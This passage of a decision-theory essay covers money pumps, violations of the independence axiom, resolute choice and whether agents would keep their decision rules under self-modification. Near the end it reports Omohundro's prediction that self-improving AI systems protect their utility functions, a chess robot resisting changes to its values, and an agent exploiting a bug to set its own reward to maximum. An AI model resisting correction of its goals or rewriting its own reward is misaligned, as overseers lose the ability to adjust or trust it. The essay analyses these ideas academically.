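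Benavoli and colleagues thus give a reason for keeping a violation that does not depend on error or lack of computing power. However, it is the designer's reason, and the agent might not share it. Absolute priority can also make the task irrelevant. If every action carries a tiny and slightly different chance of leading to disobedience, no two options are ever tied on obedience, so the task never affects what the system does.

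### Which pumps matter?

Gustafsson argues that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on its luck in avoiding money pumps. Bales disagrees, at least when the aim is to predict behaviour, because immunity to exploitation that never happens brings no benefit. For exploitation to be likely, others must know about the agent's vulnerable preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so. If those preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

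He points out that company boards often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even if no member does. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the danger of exploitation is slight or the advantages outweigh it. Satisfying the axioms isn't much protection, since fraud, threats and superior knowledge of the stock market also work on agents who satisfy them. It may also take a lot of resources.

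This is a good reason to doubt that competition will remove every violation, but a challenger should have to show more. An agent can lose through gaps even without an exploiter, as the holiday puzzle shows. Bales concedes that an adversary could look for whatever weakness an agent has, and that access to an AI system's source code might make this easier.

The standard should therefore depend on whether a design is meant to refute EU maximisation as a norm or as a prediction. In either case, its proponent should first state the outcome space, the agent's preferences and how it chooses over time. The agent passes a finite series of choices, known to it in advance, if it never carries out a plan when at the start it preferred another plan that it could have carried out. Where chance is involved, the plans should be compared by their prospects at the start, since EU maximisers can be unlucky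 too. The design must pass every such series, however far-fetched, to refute the norm, but it can count against the prediction by passing those it is likely to meet, including any that a well-informed adversary would arrange. If it passes only by acting against its preferences at the time, as resolute violators of independence may have to, its proponent must also explain why that isn't a defect.

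Agents with cyclic preferences fail even the weaker test if someone is likely to exploit the cycle. Agents with preference gaps fail if they settle each choice at random, but Petersen's theorems show that they can pass the stricter test by following DSM. Agents that violate only continuity can pass the stricter test without any special rule.

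## Can an agent violate the independence axiom without paying for it?

Petersen's theorems protect an agent whose only departure from expected-utility maximisation is that its preferences have gaps. They don't cover an agent that can rank any two gambles but lets the ranking depend on what the gambles have in common, which the independence axiom forbids. The Allais preferences are an example. The standard form of the Allais paradox can be pictured as a lottery with a hundred tickets, in which the agent holds one ticket without knowing its number.

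| Option | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| The gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| The 11 per cent chance | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| The 10 per cent chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people choose the sure million from the first two options and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million from the last two. In each pair, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option the agent chooses, and the other 11 tickets present the same choice in both pairs. An agent that satisfies independence ignores the 89 tickets, so if it prefers the chance at $5 million in one pair, it also prefers it in the other.

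### A rule that fits the Allais choices

In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends the reasoning behind the Allais choices. The sure million has a much higher minimum than the gamble, which could leave the agent with nothing. The last two options have the same minimum, so the agent can reasonably choose the larger prize at nearly the same odds. She cites two experiments from 1968 in which about 40 per cent of subjects made the Allais choices. When the experimenter asked which of two written arguments was more logical, 80 per cent in one experiment and 50 per cent in the other chose this reasoning over the case for independence. According to Buchak, people also tend to keep these preferences after hearing the argument against them, unlike intransitive preferences. This evidence doesn't show that the preferences are rational, but it does count against treating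 them as a simple mistake.

An EU maximiser can be cautious about money only by valuing each extra dollar less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. EU theory can explain either preference only by giving the second cup a lower utility than the first. The theory also links attitudes to small risks with attitudes to large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an EU maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

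Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, separates how much an agent values a prize from how much it minds risk. The agent lists the possible utilities from worst to best, starts with the worst, and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the lowest utility and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p². If a gamble has probability p of yielding at least a given utility, then p² is the probability that two independent plays both do. This agent therefore values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent plays.

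Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The sure million then scores 1, and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.0200, and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million scores 0.11² = 0.0121. The agent therefore prefers the sure million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance in the second, which are the Allais preferences. An EU maximiser with the same utilities chooses the option with a chance of $5 million both times, by 1.09 to 1 and by 0.20 to 0.11.

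In a single choice, because r always rises with p, improving any possible result makes a gamble more valuable to the agent, and the agent never prefers one gamble to another that gives it at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that this can hold even for an agent that puts infinite weight on the worst result.

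But the rule is sensitive to how finely someone describes the outcomes. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives the example of equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2, which score 5/9 when r(p) = p². If we merge the two lower outcomes and assign the result 1/4, which is their score as a separate gamble, the whole gamble scores only 4/9. In EU theory, merging outcomes doesn't change the score as long as each merged outcome gets its average utility. Buchak accepts that her rule applies only to final outcomes, meaning those whose value depends on nothing further.

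A million dollars isn't final in this sense, because a life with a million dollars can still go well or badly. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sure million scores 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the Allais pattern disappears. Replacing the square in r with another power doesn't bring it back. Buchak replies that money protects people mainly against the worst possibilities, so the curves should be lopsided. With lopsided curves and a smaller utility for $5 million, she recovers the pattern. She adds that people who consider the Allais choices set such complications aside. A designer can avoid this dispute by building an agent that cares about the prizes themselves, and the rest of the argument assumes such an agent.

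### From the Allais choices to a money pump

Suppose the lottery's organisers reveal the result in two stages, first announcing whether the agent's ticket is one of the 89 or one of the eleven. If it is one of the eleven, the sure option still pays $1 million, while the gamble now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Evaluated on its own, that chance scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.653, so the agent now prefers it to the million.

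An exploiter can use this reversal to take money from the agent. The agent starts with the gamble and pays a fee to swap it for the sure million. If its ticket turns out to be one of the eleven, it pays a second fee to swap the million for the 10/11 chance of $5 million. It then holds what it would have held by keeping the gamble, less two fees. If its ticket is one of the other 89, it gets a million less one fee, when the gamble would have paid the full million.

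Suppose each fee lowers utility by 0.005. At the start the agent has three plans: keep the gamble (0.9901), buy the sure million and stick with it (0.995), or buy it and swap back if the ticket is one of the eleven (0.985). A naive agent adopts the second plan but ends up carrying out the third, which it ranked last. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would swap back, so it keeps the gamble and pays no fees, but it misses the plan it likes best. A resolute agent buys the sure million and refuses to swap back.

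*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that makes even a sophisticated agent pay for nothing. With the same numbers, the agent now starts with the sure million. If its ticket is one of the eleven, someone will offer to swap the million for the 10/11 chance, free of charge. Before the announcement, the agent can pay a fee to have that offer cancelled. A sophisticated agent knows that it would accept the swap, which would in effect leave it with the gamble at 0.9901. It therefore pays the fee and ends up with a million minus the fee, whichever ticket it holds. It could have had the full million by refusing both offers.

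| How the agent chooses | Starts with the gamble | Starts with the sure million |
|---|---|---|
| Naively | The gamble, less one or two fees (0.985) | The gamble (0.9901) |
| With sophistication | The gamble (0.9901) | The sure million, less a fee (0.995) |
| Resolutely | The sure million, less a fee (0.995) | The sure million (1) |

The sophisticated agent would pay any fee below 0.0099. If every dollar up to the first million matters equally to it, that is almost $9,900 to remove an option it could have declined. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, likewise argues that Buchak's theory in general can lead an agent to choose a strategy that is worse than an available alternative in every state of the world. Replying to Briggs and another critic, Buchak grants that her theory has some drawbacks but maintains that agents who follow it are rational.

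Even without an exploiter, the agent has a reason to avoid information. If someone offers to tell it for free whether its ticket is one of the eleven before it chooses between the sure million and the gamble, it does better by its own preferences to refuse. Without the information, it takes the sure million. With the information, it would gamble on the $5 million whenever its ticket was one of the eleven, so it values choosing with the information at only 0.9901 and would pay to stay ignorant. An EU maximiser never has this reason to refuse free information, because knowing more can't lower the expected utility of its best plan unless learning itself has a cost or side effect.

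Not every Allais chooser follows Buchak's rule. Someone might be exactly indifferent between a million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, in which case neither of these pumps would work on her. Gustafsson describes another pump that would. A fair coin decides which lottery she gets. On heads she holds the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and on tails she holds the gamble. Once the coin has landed, she will pay two pennies to swap whichever she holds for the alternative she prefers. Before the toss, her package gives her a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. Planning to swap on both heads and tails leaves these chances exactly the same. If she looks ahead, she sees that swapping will cost her two pennies and gain her nothing, so she pays one penny now to rule it out, even though she could have kept the package for free.

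### What foresight can fix

Buchak defends her theory against a simpler pump by the philosopher James M. Joyce. Jacob values every dollar equally and uses r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. A second offers him 50 cents to take the other side of that bet. Jacob evaluates each offer separately. The first bet is worth 0.3² × $1 = 9 cents to him, and he would want at least 51 cents to take the second, because −1 + 0.7² = −0.51. So he refuses both, although taking both would leave him 40 cents richer whether or not the event occurs.

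Buchak answers that Jacob refuses only if he treats each bet as the last he will see. If he knows about both, he compares whole plans and buys both bets. She doesn't think he is irrational if he never hears of the second bookmaker, because he then never knowingly rejects a way of getting the money. That fits the requirement that an agent know the series of offers in advance.

Her answer works for Jacob because once he holds the first bet, the second removes his risk, so he still wants to complete the plan. The lottery is harder, because an agent whose ticket is one of the eleven no longer wants what it planned. Planning over the whole package then helps only if the agent will carry out the plan anyway.

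### Do risks that have passed still matter?

*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, uses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond to explain what an agent must give up to violate independence. Hammond assumed that an agent carries out its plans and obeys Separability, which means that its choices depend only on what can still happen. If the agent in the lottery learns that its ticket is one of the eleven, the same outcomes remain possible whether the other 89 tickets would have paid a million or nothing. The agent must therefore choose the same way in both lotteries, and since it carries out its plans, it must have planned the same way in both. An Allais chooser plans differently in the two lotteries, so it must break one of Hammond's assumptions.

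The post argues that an agent needs only the first of these assumptions to be safe from pumps. It can keep to its plans and let its choices depend on risks that have already passed. Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book, took this position. (The post at first counted sophisticated choice as safe too, but its author conceded the point when Thornley objected that sophisticated agents can end up paying for what they could have kept.)

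Defenders of resoluteness disagree about why the past should matter. Gustafsson attributes one answer to the philosopher David Gauthier. When the agent's ticket is one of the eleven, keeping the million leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the plan, because without the plan it would have paid the fee. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant. The alternative to keeping the million is now the 10/11 chance, which the agent prefers, so the plan no longer serves the agent's goals.

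The economist Mark Machina thought that an agent could care directly about risks it has run. In his example, a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she was indifferent before, and she doesn't want to toss again. It still matters to her that Benjamin might have won, and that seems reasonable.

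Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but thinks she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Once the outcomes are described this way, the mother is no longer a counterexample to independence. He finds no comparable difference in outcomes for an agent that cares about having made a plan or about not being money-pumped. When the ticket is one of the eleven, he regards the lost chances on the other 89 as a sunk cost.

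He also considers agents that make themselves unable to deviate, or that change their preferences when they adopt a plan. Either would be an extra option at the start, and an exploiter could charge so much for it that the agent would decline, leaving the pump to work as before. This is a good reply to the proposal to escape by an act of commitment. It is weaker against a machine that ordinarily chooses by picking a plan and carrying it out, since there is no separate act of commitment to charge for.

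Rabinowicz favours the milder rule of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to deviate. This rule would protect the woman choosing between the hospital and the orchestra, but not an Allais chooser, who does prefer to deviate.

In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley raised Gustafsson's dilemma that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them. The author replied that the agent's preferences had always been about whole courses of events and never change. On this view, the score of 1.653 reflects what the agent would choose if the lottery had started with eleven tickets, not a preference that the agent has now and suppresses.

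I think a designer can use this answer, but it has a drawback. The agent is consistent, but it will choose differently from a newcomer who faces the same remaining prizes and chances and wants them just as much. Gustafsson considers this irrational because it violates Separability. But Hammond's result shows that anyone who keeps to their plans and accepts Separability has already accepted independence. Separability is attractive, and it gives people who accept it good grounds to reject Allais preferences. The pump alone gives other people no reason to reject them, since the resolute agent never loses anything in it.

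### Worlds that didn't happen

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute challenged the same principle on different grounds in a December 2022 LessWrong comment, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length. He wrote that, as far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, because it picks the policy that looks best by its original probabilities and follows it whatever it observes.

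The usual argument for being updateless is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $50. On heads, it gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $1 million minus half of $50, or $499,975, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gets the agent nothing. An agent that cares only about what can still happen refuses, so it never gets the million on heads.

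Garrabrant argues that the money pump for independence relies on the same step. The pump works only if the agent, on learning that its ticket is one of the 11, stops considering the other 89. Someone who thinks it reasonable to pay the predictor can't take that step for granted. He concludes only that rational agents may have a utility function but don't have to.

Paying the predictor doesn't itself violate independence. The million on heads depends on the policy, so the mixtures that result from paying and refusing have no common part. One reader noticed this after first thinking that paying was a violation, because refusing beats paying on tails, while paying beats refusing when the million is mixed in. An agent can pay the predictor and still maximise expected money over policies. Updateless decision theory, the best-known proposal of this kind, usually takes that form. Garrabrant accepted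 this but pointed out that the theory doesn't require it. An updateless agent could have any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and it would choose the policy that led to its favourite lottery.

Another reader found it crazy for an agent to base its actions on worlds it can no longer affect. In counterfactual mugging, the agent does have some influence on the other world, because the prediction depends on its policy. The lottery also has a predictor, the agent itself, although nothing the agent does after the announcement can change what the 89 tickets pay. If the agent expects to swap, it pays the fee in advance and loses it even when its ticket is one of the 89. A disposition to refuse the swap therefore saves money in worlds where nobody offers it. The parallel supports Garrabrant only for people who already think the agent should pay in counterfactual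 mugging.

A third objection was that coherence doesn't apply to updateless agents, because such an agent chooses a single policy once and has no second decision that could conflict with the first. The reader who raised this saw it as a defect in updatelessness, and concluded that neither side could use its own incomplete theory to refute the other. A single policy will often fit some utility function, so an experimenter testing such an agent would have to start copies of it in different lotteries, such as the two Allais pairs, and compare their choices.

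### Fairness between possible outcomes

Garrabrant has also proposed his own rule, which he calls geometric rationality. The agent has several utility functions, each running from 0 to 1 and each with a weight. It calculates a lottery's expected utility on each function, then takes the weighted geometric mean of those expected utilities. For two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities. With only one function, the agent is an ordinary EU maximiser.

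His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice would like to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and Bob is hoping for a job in California that he would like even more. They put his chance of getting it at 80 per cent. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these will do:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

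If California is out of the question, Boston scores √(0.4 × 0.3) = 0.346 and Atlanta √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.283, so the couple chooses Boston. With an 80 per cent chance of California and Boston as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.40 and Bob's is 0.86, for a score of 0.587. With Atlanta as the fallback, the figures are 0.48 and 0.82, for a score of 0.627, so they choose Atlanta. Bob already does well if he gets the job, so they choose the city Alice prefers if he doesn't. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

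The job falls through, and someone offers to let them move to Boston instead if they pay a penny. If they considered only what was still possible, they would pay. According to Garrabrant, they turn the offer down because they are happy with Atlanta, given what Bob stood to gain.

Several readers objected. One proposed adding whether Bob got the job to the description of each outcome. This makes the couple an EU maximiser under the new description, but it needs the same independent evidence as any other re-description. Another thought that Bob should get his way and compensate Alice, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming a decision too big for compensation to work well. The reader who suggested compensation also cited a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. That reader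 said the couple has a decision procedure but no preferences of its own. But Harsanyi assumed that the group satisfies the expected-utility axioms, so his theorem can't show that it ought to.

Geometric agents sometimes strictly prefer a random choice to every option it might select, which EU maximisers never do. With the utilities above, a one-in-four chance of Atlanta and otherwise Boston gives Alice 0.5 and Bob 0.25. This scores 0.354, which is higher than either city scores for certain. But the couple are easy to exploit if they ignore earlier draws when choosing again. Whichever city the draw selects, drawing again scores higher, so they would keep paying small sums for another draw. To avoid this, they have to treat the first draw as final, as Machina's mother does.

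A preference for randomising can be useful when agents with different goals combine. One reader recalled an example in which one AI system wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn at least 60 per cent into staples. A merged system that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, and the system with the other goal would never agree to that. Both might accept a merger that gave each goal an even chance. Another reader pointed out that they could toss a coin first and then build an EU maximiser for the winner. That would solve the problem, and the non-EU preference would last only until the coin toss.

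### When the probabilities are unknown

Ambiguity causes a second family of violations. In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The first preference suggests that the probability of black is below a third, and the second that it is above a third.

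A maxmin agent has these preferences because it considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. If $100 has a utility of 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, since there may be no black balls. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, while a bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more permissive rules, such as allowing any option that maximises expected utility under at least one of the probabilities in the set. Those rules permit the Ellsberg choices but don't explain them, and agents that follow them resemble agents with preferential gaps.

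The lottery pump also works on the maxmin agent, and can take much more money from it. Suppose the agent holds the bet on black or yellow, and will learn whether the ball is yellow before the exact colour is revealed. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent can swap its remaining bet on black for one on red. It will swap, because the probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1, while that of black is between 0 and 2/3. But judged before the news, the plan to swap lowers its minimum probability of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. A sophisticated maxmin agent that values every dollar equally would therefore pay up to $33 of a $100 prize to prevent the offer or avoid hearing the news. A resolute maxmin agent would pay nothing, because it would turn down the swap and keep its original bet.

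### The price of being resolute

Agents of all three kinds can therefore meet the standard for being unexploitable if they rank whole plans at the start and carry out the one they rank highest, because no plan they could have carried out was better by their own preferences. They fail if they choose naively or with sophistication, and not only in far-fetched cases, because unwanted information can leave them worse off even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

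In return, a resolute agent has to keep track of past risks, and its designer has to specify when its plans begin. If a plan begins with each new offer, the agent is naive again. If it begins when the agent is switched on, every risk the agent has run or expects to run can affect what it does now.

That also brings the agent closer to an EU maximiser. Thoma and Weisberg note that Buchak's cautious agent, if it values each dollar equally, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299, because it values the bet at −100 + ¼ × 399, or minus 25 cents. If it instead expects a hundred such bets, with independent results, and plans for all of them together, accepting them all brings in $9,950 on average, with a standard deviation of about $2,000. The agent values this plan at the average of the worse of two such totals, which is still roughly $8,800, so it accepts all the bets that it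 would have refused singly.

Stuart Armstrong published a general result of this kind on LessWrong in 2009. An agent that isn't drawn to risk should behave more like an EU maximiser the more independent lotteries of limited size it expects to face, even if it rejects independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, which reports the result, objects that it requires gains and losses to add up, whereas wealth often compounds. Where the result applies, a resolute agent's caution affects its choices mainly when a risk is large compared with everything else it expects to face, as it is for someone holding a single ticket worth a million dollars.

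## Would the agent keep its decision rule if it could rewrite itself?

A resolute agent is safe from money pumps only while it stays resolute, and an agent that can rewrite its own program might not. The second standard tests for this by offering the agent a replacement for its decision rule. The agent predicts how the replacement would handle the problems ahead and judges the results by its current preferences. It is stable if it does not prefer the replacement. The test would be worthless if the agent used the preferences it would have after the change, because an agent that wants nothing in particular is content with any result. An agent that would change its rule if it could fails the test even if its code is locked.

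### Letting a rule choose its successor

A money pump shows only that a rule does badly in one series of choices. The rule might do well enough elsewhere to make up for it, and decision rules are meant to weigh good situations against bad ones. In *On choosing how to choose*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) therefore uses each rule to judge itself. He calls a rule self-recommending if someone who used it to choose among decision rules could permissibly choose that same rule.

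In his main test, a person will face one choice between two options, and the utility of each depends on which of two states the world is in. The person doesn't yet know the four utilities and thinks each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. EU maximisation passes, and would pass whatever problems the person expected, because it yields the highest expected utility in every problem and so the highest average over all of them. The proof assumes that the person's choices don't affect the probabilities of the states.

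Buchak's risk-weighted rule fails this test when the agent applies it to each problem separately. If the first state has a probability of 0.3, a cautious agent with r(p) = p² expects to do better with a milder exponent, between 1.2 and 2. An agent with an exponent of 1.5 would rather have one between 1.05 and 1.5. Both agents want to change, but neither would rather have an exponent of 1, which is EU maximisation. A risk-seeking agent with an exponent of 0.5 prefers any exponent between 0.5 and 1.1 to its own, including 1. Among the exponents that Pettigrew tried between 0.5 and 2, an exponent of 1 was the only one that an agent would keep.

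The cause is the same reversal that exposed the lottery agent to a pump. A resolute agent avoids it by deciding in advance what to do in each possible problem. No replacement could do better by the agent's own standards, because the agent has already picked the best available policy. The result therefore counts against agents that apply Buchak's rule afresh each time, but not against resolute ones.

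Most of the rules that Pettigrew examines for agents with a set of probabilities also fail, at least for some sets. In many cases every probability in the set favours replacing the rule with ordinary EU maximisation at the midpoint of the set. Choosing the option with the best worst case passes, but only because the agent might face a problem in which both options yield 0, which makes the worst case 0 under any rule. A rule that permits everything also passes, so passing is at most a necessary condition for a good rule.

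### Does self-improvement lead to expected utility?

Omohundro predicted that a self-improving system would first remove whatever wastes its resources, until it chose as an EU maximiser would. It would then protect the utility function it had arrived at, because a different function would lead it to act in ways that look bad from its present point of view. He expected such systems to copy their utility functions and lock the copies away in safe places. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

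The first part requires that every departure from EU maximisation leave the system worse off by its own standards. Even cyclic preferences, which look like the easiest case, don't always do this. One of Omohundro's travellers prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. A successor with transitive preferences has to give up at least one of these three preferences. Suppose it ranks Berkeley first and Palo Alto last. Offered just those two cities, it will choose Berkeley, but the present traveller would rather it chose Palo Alto. A traveller who expects only isolated offers of two cities therefore has reason not to build this successor, or any other transitive one. This changes if a long series of offers is likely, so it matters, as Bales stresses, whether anyone is in a position to exploit the agent.

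The traveller also has difficulty when it is offered all three cities at once. It could build a successor that would settle in Berkeley, San Francisco or Palo Alto, and its preferences among these three successors form the same cycle as its preferences among the cities. Whichever it builds, it would rather have built another. This is certainly a failure of stability, but it doesn't lead the traveller to any particular utility function.

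A LessWrong post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, proves a theorem that comes closer to what Omohundro needs. In its setting, the retiring leader of an organisation must choose a successor before anyone knows what decision the successor will face. The post calls a leader reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would bring about the same results as the leader in every possible situation, the leader's choice of successor leads to those same results.

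The cautious agent from the Allais lottery is not a stable leader. If its successor will hold a ticket in that lottery, the agent prefers to appoint someone who would keep the million if the ticket is one of the eleven. In that position the agent itself would take the chance of $5 million, so it appoints someone who would not act as it would. According to the theorem, only EU maximisers avoid this in every case.

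The theorem assumes that the leader's choice depends only on the lotteries on offer. Resolute agents violate this assumption by considering risks that have passed, as do agents that follow Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), by considering options they have turned down. Someone who accepts the assumption has already accepted most of what is in dispute. The theorem also uses a broad definition of an EU maximiser, which allows a second utility function to break ties in the first, a third to break ties in the second, and so on. Some agents that violate continuity therefore count as stable.

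### When an EU maximiser leaves itself alone

Some agents with a utility function do not protect it from change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that at each step acts on the world and chooses its policy or utility function for the next. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ.

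In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 in all circumstances. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent leaves its utility function alone, it expects an average of 0.6 a step, for a total of 6. After the change, it would play carelessly and average 0.1 a step by its original utility function, for a total of 1.

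The agent's choice depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent uses whatever utility function it will have at the time, so it values the change at 10 and types the command. An "ignorant" agent assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now even if it modifies itself, so it values both options at 6 and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees how it would play after the change and judges the result by its present utility function. It values the change at 1 and staying as it is at 6, so it does not type the command.

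Everitt and colleagues (2016) prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only ever adopt policies that are also optimal by its original utility function. It may still rewrite itself to run faster. The theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches, and assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on the modifications themselves. Hibbard had shown earlier that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which left open the possibility that other optimal policies make harmful modifications. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

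Any resolute agent, meaning one that carries out the plan it judged best at the start, has no use for a different plan by its own standards. An EU maximiser has the advantage that it doesn't need to be resolute. Under the theorem's conditions, the plan that looks best at the start still looks best at every later step, so the agent can forget its plan, choose again, and do the same thing. This stability can have unwelcome effects. If a designer makes an agent try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, and these lower its expected utility, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop trying them.

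The result also depends on perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. Because the agent discounts the future, a modification that will do great harm much later looks like a small mistake now. In the worst case, the loss after t steps is ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss could reach that maximum after about 67 steps. If the agent optimises perfectly, errors about the environment, the utility function or the discount rate do not grow this way. These worst cases are not forecasts, but they mean that an EU maximiser built from real hardware has no guarantee of stability either.

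### The pizza contract

For agents with preferential gaps, the best-known argument from self-modification is Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had argued four years earlier that a committee whose members can each veto a trade is unexploitable even though no utility function describes it. Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee has a reason to change itself. David and John have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

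| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and mushroom, meaning they won't swap either for the other, and the gap remains when pepperoni replaces mushroom.

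Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. Whether both benefit depends on how likely each offer is. Suppose they will get a single offer, with a one in four chance that they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and a three in four chance that they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
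|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

If both simply give up their vetoes, David is worse off, because he gives up anchovy much more often than he gains it. The randomised contract solves this by leaving the chance of anchovy at 75 per cent and replacing all the mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

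Wentworth and Lorell generalise the trick. Whenever a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them, it can fill in the missing preferences at random in a way that leaves C as likely as before and shifts probability from A to B. If no such A, B and C exist, a utility function over the states already fits the system's preferences. They conclude that a system with missing preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that only a utility maximiser has no further incentive to change.

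### What the contract depends on

David and John are oddly short-sighted, because they think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they use their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and suggest that it could describe a system that chooses myopically after a designer, or evolution, has shaped it with the future in mind. In a comment on his own post, Petersen says this is where the argument fails as a general result. The agent in the argument looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that compares whole policies sees that the veto policy gives less on both utilities than the randomised one. DSM then rules out the veto policy, without a contract or any change to the agent's preferences.

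If David and John do look ahead, the contract has to change. For instance, they may want mushroom because vegetarians will later offer sausage for it. A mushroom pizza then becomes less valuable as time runs out or as they learn that there are fewer vegetarians around. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the pair would probably have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking of pizzas.

Drafting contracts also takes work. In the example, John gains only 0.25 from the randomised contract, so he would refuse to sign if his share of that work outweighed the gain. Some economists deny that a single utility function describes a market. Wentworth and Lorell say that if those economists are right, a third party could get rich by arranging the missing contracts. They add that most of the effort would probably go into designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople and into marketing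 them. That effort may be why the contracts don't exist.

Bargaining can fail too. If John gives up his veto entirely, both gain if David gives up his with any probability between 1/6 and 2/3. David wants it near 1/6 and John wants it near 2/3, and they may never agree. If they also disagree about which offers are likely, there might be no probability that both find attractive, though a side bet could sometimes fix this. A single agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to bargain with anyone, but it still has to pick one of the improvements, and its preferences don't determine which.

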